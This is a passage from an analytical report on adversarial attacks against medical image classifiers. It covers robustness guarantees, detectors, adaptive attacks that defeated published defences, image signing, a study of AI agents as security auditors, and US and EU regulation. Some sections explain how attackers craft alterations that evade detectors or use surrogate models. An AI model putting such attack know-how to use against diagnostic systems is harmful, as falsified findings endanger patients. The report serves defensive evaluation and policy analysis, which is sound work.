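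| Radius | Grey levels if spread evenly | Colon tissue, nine classes | Chest X-ray, COVID-19, two classes | Chest X-ray, pneumonia, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 82.0, 81.8 | 69.4, 69.0 | 42.4, 40.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 82.0, 81.0 | 69.4, 68.4 | 42.4, 35.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 76.6, 74.8 | 53.0, 52.8 | 34.6, 33.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 76.6, 73.2 | 53.0, 52.6 | 34.6, 32.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 54.0, 45.6 | not reported | not reported |

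The results for colon tissue are good at small radii. On chest X-rays, the guarantees at a radius of 0.5 or more are almost worthless, because the models do little better than guessing. A classifier that labels every X-ray normal is useless for diagnosis but perfectly robust, since no alteration can change its output.

Even the largest radius in the table is small compared with real attacks. Changing every value by one percent of the range (about 2.5 grey levels) gives a total size of 3.9. A white label covering 1,000 pixels of a colour image and brightening each by half the range has a size of about 27. The guarantee therefore does not cover most laboratory attacks on images, let alone stickers, written instructions or false tumours. Hospital files contain many more pixels than research images, so the same change per pixel adds up to a larger total. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger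 images also tolerate stronger noise, but that may be less true in medicine, where a diagnosis can depend on a tiny, faint detail that noise would hide.

Some hospitals might send only low-confidence results to a doctor, so attackers also have reason to manipulate the confidence score. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) estimates limits on how far a small alteration can move a model's stated confidence away from its actual accuracy. The tests used alterations with a radius of 0.1 on 11 medical tasks. The limits held for 90 to 99 percent of the confidence ranges tested when the test images resembled those used to set the limits, but failed much more often on less familiar images. The method assumes that confidence changes no faster near an image than at the image itself, so its limits are not guaranteed, unlike Cohen's.

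### Detecting altered images

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Ma and colleagues gave some reason for optimism about this approach. They suspected that medical classifiers are easy to attack because developers use very complex networks for fairly simple tasks. According to Rodriguez and colleagues' summary, the loss of such a network changes steeply around each image, so a tiny alteration can have a large effect.

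But Ma and colleagues also found altered medical images easy to detect. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Ma and colleagues explain this by the attacks changing large areas outside the lesion. A classifier normally responds mainly to the lesion, so activity caused by the background stands out. Inside the network, a simple rule can almost separate altered medical images from genuine ones, whereas altered and genuine everyday photographs overlap. An attacker can avoid some of this evidence by changing only the lesion, as Li and colleagues did in their own attack.

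*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on CT scans of the lungs, mammograms and MRI scans of the brain. Two were neural networks that examined the image directly, and the other three applied simpler statistical methods to features that a network had extracted. A PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.004, or about one grey level, reduced the cancer classifiers' accuracy from 75.4 to 25.6 percent on CT, from 76.4 to 23.9 percent on mammograms and from 92.4 to 7.7 percent on MRI.

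The best detector, a ResNet, correctly sorted 100 percent of the CT and mammography images into altered and genuine, and 90 percent of the MRI images. The weakest, a random forest, correctly sorted only 67.1 percent of the mammograms. All the detectors had more trouble with smaller alterations, though these also affected the classifier less. Joel and colleagues trained the detectors on images from a method very similar to PGD, so the test mainly shows that a detector can recognise a kind of attack it has already seen.

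They also compared detection with adversarial training on test sets in which half the images were altered. Detection worked better on mammograms (76.4 percent accuracy compared with 66.6 percent), and adversarial training worked better on MRI (87.9 percent compared with 74.1 percent). For both mammograms and MRI, combining the two methods was less accurate than using the better one alone. The accuracy figures for detection exclude the altered images that the detector caught, and a hospital would still have to diagnose those patients, perhaps by taking another scan.

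### Attackers who know about the defence

None of Joel's attacks was designed to fool the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to search for an image that produces the wrong finding and that the detector classifies as normal. The same kind of calculation works for both goals.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested adaptive attacks on five defences from leading conferences in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. The team included Yisroel Mirsky, who also led the authorised test on a CT scanner. They rebuilt each defence, confirmed that it worked against the attacks in its original paper, and then attacked it with alterations no larger than those attacks had used. Where a defence was mathematically difficult to attack, they designed the alteration using a simplified version, or tried several methods and kept the best result.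 The table gives accuracy in percent, with the defence in place for both attacks.

| Defence | Images | Unaltered images | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity in the network | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Several networks, with averaged answers | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |
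| Detector combined with adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Detector combined with adversarial training | Retinal scan | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

The AUROC of the first detector in the table for telling altered images from genuine ones fell from 0.969 to 0, so it rated the altered images as less suspicious than the genuine ones. The group of averaged networks failed even though it had also gone through adversarial training.

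Levy and colleagues conclude that these defences provide no security, which goes slightly too far. The defence in the last row raised its classifier's accuracy on attacked images from zero to 14.1 percent. The researchers also had full access to most of the systems, which an outsider might not have. But they attacked the noise remover without access to the target model, by developing the attack on surrogate models with the same defence, and still reduced accuracy to 3 percent. They add that attackers may be able to buy a medical product and extract its model. In two cases they replaced the original network because it performed poorly on their data, so those results may not apply exactly to the published versions.

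The experiments are strong evidence against relying on a secret or untested defence. They also show that a high detection rate means little if researchers tested the detector only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

### A detector supposedly immune to adaptive attacks

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) presents a simple detector for radiology. It adds a little random noise to an image and compares the classifier's scores before and after. Noise should barely affect the score of a genuine image, but it can disrupt a carefully computed alteration and push the score back towards the original finding, so a large change suggests an attack. The method does not require a second model, and it repeats the noise eight times so that one unlucky sample does not distort the result.

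One detector was tested on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, with three kinds of network and four kinds of attack. It caught 94.8 percent of altered images on average, with a range of 81.7 to 99.8 percent, and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine ones. If one image in 10,000 were altered, a hospital would get about 316 false alarms for each attack it caught. That is fewer than the roughly 700 from the best radiologist in the mammogram study, but still a heavy workload.

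Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method. They did not try to build one, and their experiments favoured the detector because each repeated attack stopped as soon as the classifier's finding changed. Many altered images therefore probably scored just past the cutoff, where a little noise could push them back across it. A real attacker could continue until the classifier was confident in the wrong finding, as Finlayson and colleagues did.

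The main results also exclude failed attacks. This is partly reasonable, since a failed attack does no harm, but it makes the detection rate look higher. In a separate test on chest X-rays that kept the failures, the detector caught 98 percent of attacks on images that the classifier had originally labelled with high confidence. A dishonest clinic would choose borderline images, which the classifier had labelled correctly but less confidently. For these, the reported totals imply a detection rate of about 80 percent and a false alarm rate of about 7 percent.

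An attacker could also try to defeat the method by searching for an alteration that works on average across many noisy copies. This is plausible because, as Levy and colleagues note, researchers have already made alterations that survive interference, and Ono's team designed its heartbeat waveform to work under many random shifts in timing. The attack might require larger changes, and nobody can know how well it would work without trying it. The tests show that the detector catches common attacks that are not designed to avoid it, but they do not support the claim of immunity.

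### Signing and encrypting images

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals should rely less on machine learning and more on ordinary computer security to defend against manipulated images. A malware scanner has to accept files written entirely by an attacker, whereas a hospital creates its own images and can protect them from the moment of capture. The argument is strongest when the imaging scanner and the classifier are in the same building, and weaker when outside clinics send images or the classifier runs in another company's data centre.

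A scanner can protect its images with digital signatures. A program first computes a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one pixel. An intruder who can replace the image may be able to replace the hash too, so the scanner signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the machine. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create a valid one.

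For a chest X-ray, the acquisition workstation would sign the finished file before sending it to the PACS. The classifier would recompute the hash, check the signature and reject the file if they did not match. It would also have to reject unsigned files, or an intruder could delete the signature. The original signature may also no longer match after legitimate changes, such as when the PACS compresses an image or removes the patient's name. The hospital therefore has to keep the original or let the PACS sign the new version. If the PACS can sign, anyone who takes it over may be able to sign altered images.

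Encrypted DICOM transfer prevents someone on the network from reading an image or changing it unnoticed, and the two machines can use certificates to confirm each other's identity. The protection ends when the file arrives, so an intruder inside the PACS can still alter stored images, and a company that relays files can alter them after decrypting them. Poor configuration can also defeat the encryption, as in the CT scanner test.

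A hospital can also check an examination by comparing the classifier's copy with the archived original, or by sending the original by a separate route to a second classifier with a different design. Bortsova's experiments suggest that an alteration made for one design often works less well on another. But an alteration made before the two routes separate would leave the copies identical and might fool both classifiers.

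Figures on how many hospitals use these protections are limited. Levy and colleagues write that the DICOM standard has a field for signatures, citing a document from 2001, and that some scanners can create them. The technology is therefore available, but this does not show that hospitals turn it on or that classifiers check the signatures. On encryption, Mirsky and colleagues report unencrypted hospital traffic, and Huq and Alves found that hardly any exposed imaging servers used the encrypted port. Exposed servers are probably less secure than most, so that finding should not be applied to hospitals in general.

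### What a signature stops

A signature made at capture is most effective against an intruder. The small computer that researchers hid between the CT workstation and the hospital network could still have intercepted scans, but it could not have changed a signed scan without invalidating the signature. The same applies to someone who breaks into the archive later. To alter a scan undetected, an intruder would have to take over the workstation before it signed the image, steal the private key, or disable the check at the classifier.

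A company that forwards retinal photographs can delay or delete them, but cannot alter a positive image to produce a negative result without invalidating the clinic's signature. This protection fails if the company also processes the images and the classifier accepts the company's own signature. The classifier's operator then has to trust the company or request the original image as well.

A signature shows that nobody has changed a recording since it was signed, but not that the recording shows the patient accurately, so it gives almost no protection against an attacker who alters what the device captures. If someone puts a patterned sticker on a phone camera, the phone records the altered view and signs it correctly. In the ECG experiment, the false waveform entered the signal before the target device digitised it, so the device would have signed the combined signal as genuine.

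A submitter who controls the signing device can usually get around the protection too. A clinic that keeps the key on its own computer could alter a photograph of a mole before signing it. An insurer could require cameras that store the key in tamper-resistant hardware and sign each picture as they take it. The clinic would then have to attack the camera, photograph an altered picture on a screen, or choose a misleading angle or another mole. These methods take more effort and might leave visible clues, but a signature would not expose them.

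The defence is therefore strongest against intruders and intermediaries, who usually have weaker reasons than submitters to change a finding. Hospitals still have good reason to use it, because it also detects false tumours and accidental file damage without reducing the classifier's accuracy. An insurer that receives images from clinics also needs other measures, such as audits and comparisons with earlier images.

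### AI agents as security auditors

Many hospitals lack the specialists to test a classifier's defences themselves. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) examined whether AI agents could do some of this work. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions. It had to write and run its own code for four tests, combine the results into a score and save a report, all in at most 40 rounds of commands.

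The score is

100 × (0.35*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.20*c* + 0.20*d*).

Each letter stands for a result from 0 to 1. The first, *a*, measures how well the model keeps its AUROC under the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack. The second, *b*, measures how hard it is to tell from the model whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. The third, *c*, measures how closely the model's stated probabilities match real outcomes, and the fourth, *d*, measures how far an input has to move towards an opposite case before the model's answer changes.

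Eniolade used six models, three that classified breast tumours from cell measurements and three that predicted deaths in intensive care. Three AI systems audited each model three times, for 54 runs in all. A run earned full marks if its score was within 5 points of a reference solution and each of the four results was within 0.10.

| AI system | Runs with full marks | Average rounds of commands | Cost of 18 runs |
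|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o stopped without saving a report. In another it saved an empty file, and in the last it got all four results right but combined them incorrectly, giving a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more than a year old when Eniolade ran the tests in June 2026, so newer systems would probably do at least as well.

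Full marks mean that an agent correctly followed step-by-step pseudocode for each attack, not that it discovered how to break a model. The models were also much simpler than an image classifier, with 30 input values for each tumour and eight for each intensive-care patient. Eniolade acknowledges that the task would need changes to test the deep networks used in radiology.

The score can be misleading. Two of the models scored perfectly against the single-step attack after adversarial training. But the attack used a simple surrogate model, and Eniolade could not tell whether the two models were robust or the surrogate was too different from them to produce an effective attack. The weighting can also hide a serious weakness. If the attack completely reversed a model's findings, the model could still score 65 by doing perfectly on the other three tests, which is enough for the framework's middle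 verdict, "conditional".

A useful audit of a diagnostic classifier would have to try adaptive attacks on its defences and test the whole product, including the steps that resize and prepare each image. The agents succeeded when given written instructions, which suggests that they could make such audits much cheaper once experts had designed them. An attacker who obtained a model could also give an agent a published description of an attack instead of learning to program it, and in this study the two reliable systems cost less than a dollar per run.

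## What regulators ask for and what manufacturers disclose

Signatures, input checks and adversarial training protect patients only if manufacturers build them into products, and regulators can insist on this before a product goes on sale. Official documents in the United States and the European Union now name adversarial inputs as a threat. But the US document is a draft recommendation, and the European one is a law that will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest. These documents show what regulators expect, but a product can satisfy them and still be easy to fool.

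### What US law requires of connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding duties for makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit. Most classifiers that receive images over a network fit this definition. The manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device is on sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and release updates as soon as possible when a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks.

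These duties suit ordinary software flaws. The developers of MONAI Label, the research program that AI agents broke into in September 2026, fixed the source code about five weeks before they released a corrected version. If the program had been a commercial cyber device, the FDA could have asked whether they released the fix as soon as possible. A weakness to adversarial inputs fits these duties less well. It would not appear in a list of software components, and the manufacturer would have to retrain the model to reduce it. The statute does not mention adversarial inputs, so the FDA has to judge whether a classifier that misreads altered images is secure enough.

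Section 524B covers only applications that manufacturers have filed since 29 March 2023. Manufacturers of devices that the FDA approved before then have to meet it only if they change a device enough to need a new application.

The FDA explains how to fulfil these duties in general cybersecurity guidance, last updated in February 2026. In Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), three lawyers point out that the guidance is non-binding and does not mandate specific technical measures. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider controls such as authentication, cryptography and security logging, and analyse their systems from an attacker's perspective. Cryptography could let a classifier reject an image that someone had changed after capture. Logs could help investigators confirm an attack, especially if they recorded a hash of every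 file the classifier received. But a manufacturer that considers only intruders in this analysis could overlook a clinic that alters its own images.

### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA deals with attacks on models more directly in its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft describes "model evasion", the FDA's name for an attack with adversarial inputs, along with other threats such as data poisoning, model theft and the leakage of private data.

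Under the draft, a manufacturer should explain why its security tests are appropriate for the risks to its model. The tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, but neither would normally reveal a weakness to adversarial inputs. Fuzz testing checks whether malformed files make the software crash or misbehave, whereas an adversarial X-ray is a well-formed file that the software processes normally. Penetration testing would not cover a dishonest clinic, which already has permission to submit images. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests without measuring how easily someone can change its classifier's findings. An FDA reviewer could still object that the tests did not address model evasion, which the draft names as a risk.

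The FDA suggests controlling model evasion through adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage this trade-off. Experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues support that warning. Input checks would catch some crude attacks, such as an implausible jump in a glucose reading, but a faintly altered X-ray can pass them because it has the right format, the right size and the patient's own anatomy.

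The draft's security section contains no request that manufacturers test their defences with adaptive attacks, which defeated all five defences that Levy and colleagues examined. It also mentions cryptographic hashes only as a protection against data poisoning, though they would also expose changes to a patient's image on its way to the classifier. The FDA's general guidance on cryptography is broad enough to cover that use.

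In a separate section of the draft, on monitoring after a product goes on sale, the FDA suggests watching for changes in the model's performance, shifts in the input data and corrupted data, such as missing values and duplicate records. Such monitoring could expose a universal perturbation that made nearly every X-ray come back normal. It might also catch an intruder who uploaded an altered scan beside the original. A few altered images would probably go unnoticed, because they would neither look corrupted nor change the averages.

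Even this monitoring is often optional. Many manufacturers use the 510(k) route, which involves showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for these applications unless the rules for that type of device require one. Manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices, but they can report an attack only if someone recognises that the device gave a wrong finding.

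The FDA's draft may do more against simple tricks than against computed noise. The agency recommends that manufacturers test, where the risk justifies it, how a model performs under foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use. It also asks for results broken down by equipment, such as camera brand. If a skin classifier gave the same answer from several angles and with several cameras, a dermatologist would have less to gain from taking many photographs and submitting the most profitable one.

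It is unclear whether the FDA has finalised the draft. The law firm Hogan Lovells still called it a draft in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, which also refers to the FDA's 2025 cybersecurity guidance. A final version would not be binding either. The FDA says in the draft that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

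### What the FDA asks applicants

FDA recommendations can still influence manufacturers, who cannot sell a device until the agency is satisfied. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions from the agency about AI devices. Some of these questions concern products with only a USB port and no internet connection, or products for which the FDA had never requested security documents.

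The article is useful evidence of how the FDA treats applicants, but it comes from a firm that advises them and has a reason to stress how demanding the agency is. It gives no figures, and its examples of the FDA's questions are about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so it does not show how often reviewers ask about adversarial inputs.

Manufacturers can find more detailed advice in CR515:2025, a report on the security of machine learning in medical devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards organisation. According to Hogan Lovells, it describes 15 types of threat. It lists adversarial evasion, which the FDA calls model evasion, separately from manipulation of the model's output. This distinction is helpful because protecting the result file does not stop a classifier from misreading the image.

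The FDA has recognised CR515, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications, but its use is voluntary. The report supplements AAMI's standard for managing security risks. It advises manufacturers to assess each threat by its possible effect on patient safety and to plan protections for each stage of a model's life. On that basis, a manufacturer might reasonably put more effort into protecting an autonomous eye-screening product than software that only reorders a radiologist's queue.

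### What the public can find out

The public sees little of this work. In the draft, the FDA tells manufacturers to put security information in the cybersecurity section of the application. It has a separate list of contents for the public summary, which includes:

- a statement that the device uses AI, and how;
- the class of model, such as a convolutional neural network, and its limitations;
- the data used to develop and test it;
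- the statistical confidence of its predictions;
- any plans for updating it.

The list has no item for security tests. A manufacturer could try hundreds of adaptive attacks on its classifier, report them all to the FDA and still publish a complete summary that mentions none of them. A public summary that omits adversarial tests is therefore poor evidence that the manufacturer ran none.

The law requires manufacturers to disclose even less. A 510(k) summary needs only enough detail for readers to understand why the FDA considered the device equivalent to an earlier one. Manufacturers may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and could argue that the details of their defences are both.

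Hospitals have good reason to want adversarial test results. A hospital choosing between two pneumothorax classifiers can compare their published accuracy, but to compare how they perform under attack, it would have to ask the manufacturers or run its own tests. No adversarial test of a cleared commercial classifier appears to be in the open literature.

Publishing more could also help attackers build a surrogate model, depending on what the manufacturer discloses. Knowing the exact network and its pretraining would help a great deal, but knowing only that a product uses a convolutional neural network hardly narrows the choice of surrogate. A manufacturer could publish its classifier's accuracy under a described set of attacks without revealing the exact network or its pretraining.

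### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

European law is more explicit. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an assessment by an outside testing body. Most diagnostic classifiers fall into this group under current rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also covers data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

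Article 15 does not specify how many attacks a classifier has to withstand, how large an alteration it has to tolerate or whether its developer has to try adaptive attacks. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets developers argue that a defence is unnecessary, for instance because a radiologist checks every result. Studies have found that doctors sometimes follow wrong AI advice, which weakens that argument, and it does not apply to products that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Technical standards could settle some of these questions.

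The article's wording may also cause problems when the attacker supplies the image. It first requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs. A clinic that sends images to another organisation's classifier is a third party, but it is authorised to send them. A developer could claim that the duty does not cover such a clinic, although the clinic has no permission to falsify images. The later passage on inputs is not limited to unauthorised parties, so the better reading is that developers must consider altered images from any source.

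Article 13 goes further than the FDA's list for public summaries. The instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that users can expect. These instructions go to the organisations that use the system, so a hospital could at least compare two products before buying one.

Developers of medical devices do not yet have to comply. Their duties under the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws,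 such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Vara's software for reporting normal mammograms, cleared in September 2026, could therefore stay on sale after the deadline without meeting Article 15. Until then, manufacturers must still follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires information security and protection against unauthorised access but does not mention adversarial inputs.

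### The proposal to move devices out of the main AI rules

Article 15 may never apply directly to medical devices, because a reform of the device regulations, proposed by the European Commission on 16 December 2025, would move the Medical Device Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. An official evaluation had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current system, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

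Developers of products in Section A have to meet both the AI Act's requirements and the law for their type of product. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product law. After the move to Section B, manufacturers would have to protect classifiers against adversarial inputs only once the device rules required it.

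Industry groups support this approach. The German association ZVEI argues in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that the approach would prevent contradictions and double regulation by putting the whole assessment procedure for AI devices into one law. The trade association MedTech Europe made a similar case during the negotiations over the delay. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* praised the European Parliament for a position that, in the association's view, did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for medical devices. It called the later deadline a "pragmatic necessity" because the standards needed to apply the requirements were not ready, but said the substance must not be delayed.

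TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, opposes the change. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published as EU health ministers met on 30 September, it warned that the reform would quietly remove medical devices from the AI Act, and it objected to fewer independent checks. Some of its members earn money from assessing devices, so they have a commercial interest in keeping those checks, as manufacturers do in making them cheaper. The objection still deserves attention, because few hospitals could test a classifier's defences themselves. A device that no longer needed an outside assessment would also fall outside the AI Act's definition of a high-risk product.

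Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that people have to trust the safety and reliability of these systems before they will use them. The German Medical Association supports the reform's aims in principle but wants changes for devices with high-risk AI, including on human oversight, according to Lobbyregister's *Vorschläge zur Regulierung von Medizinprodukten mit KI, Verbesserung der Situation geschädigter Nutzer/innen* (2026).

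Either side could be right, depending on what the device rules eventually contain. If the Commission copied Article 15's passage on adversarial inputs into them, manufacturers would have the same duty with less paperwork. If it left the passage out or took years to write the rules, no binding European rule would explicitly require manufacturers to address this threat. Manufacturers planning their tests now cannot know which will happen.

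The reform is not yet law, because the Parliament and the governments of the member states still have to agree on a final text. The Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband again criticised the exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had reported in late November that the Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

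### Which duties reach each attacker

Existing rules deal best with intruders. Section 524B requires manufacturers to fix flaws that let someone break into a device, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration. The HIPAA requirement matters because an intruder can change an image in the PACS without touching the classifier. It is evidently hard to enforce, because many imaging servers still accept connections from strangers.

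HIPAA also binds many of the companies that store or process patient data for a hospital, so it covers a typical intermediary. A manufacturer's duties are less clear here. It can secure its own forwarding software, but it has little control over a company the hospital hired to host its archive. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that manufacturers cannot fully control the environment in which their devices operate.

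An attacker who tampers with how an image is captured may never touch a computer. For example, putting a patterned sticker on a phone camera breaks no security control that a penetration tester would examine. Article 15 would still cover the resulting photograph, because it is an input designed to cause a mistake. In the US, the draft's advice on model evasion is broad enough to cover it too, but that advice is only a recommendation.

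The rules protect least against manipulation by whoever submits the image, who often has the strongest motive. Device law applies to software intended for diagnosis or treatment, so section 524B and the FDA's guidance probably do not apply to an insurer's program that checks whether a claim should be paid, even if it examines the same photograph of a mole as a hospital's classifier.

In Europe, the rules for an AI system that checks health insurance claims may depend on whether the insurer is public or private. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care. It also covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but checking a claim is neither. A public insurer's image classifier might therefore have to meet Article 15 from December 2027,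 while a private insurer could use the same classifier without that duty. The private insurer would still have a reason to protect itself, because it loses money on every false approval.

A hospital or clinic that submits manipulated inputs is liable mainly under fraud law. In the US, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to Medicare can face civil penalties and prosecution, whether they falsified the notes, swapped the photograph or added computed noise. The Florida dermatologist who went to prison for unnecessary operations was convicted without any law on adversarial inputs. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which would be easy if they found attack software on the clinic's computer and much harder if the doctor had only chosen a favourable camera angle.

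A clinic, as the operator rather than a third party, might also alter images for a classifier it runs itself, for example to persuade patients to have surgery they do not need. The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to follow the instructions and ensure that the input data they control are relevant and representative, but these duties assume that the operator wants a correct answer. The manufacturer would probably not be to blame for such deliberate misuse and might never learn of it, because it relies largely on clinics to report wrong findings.
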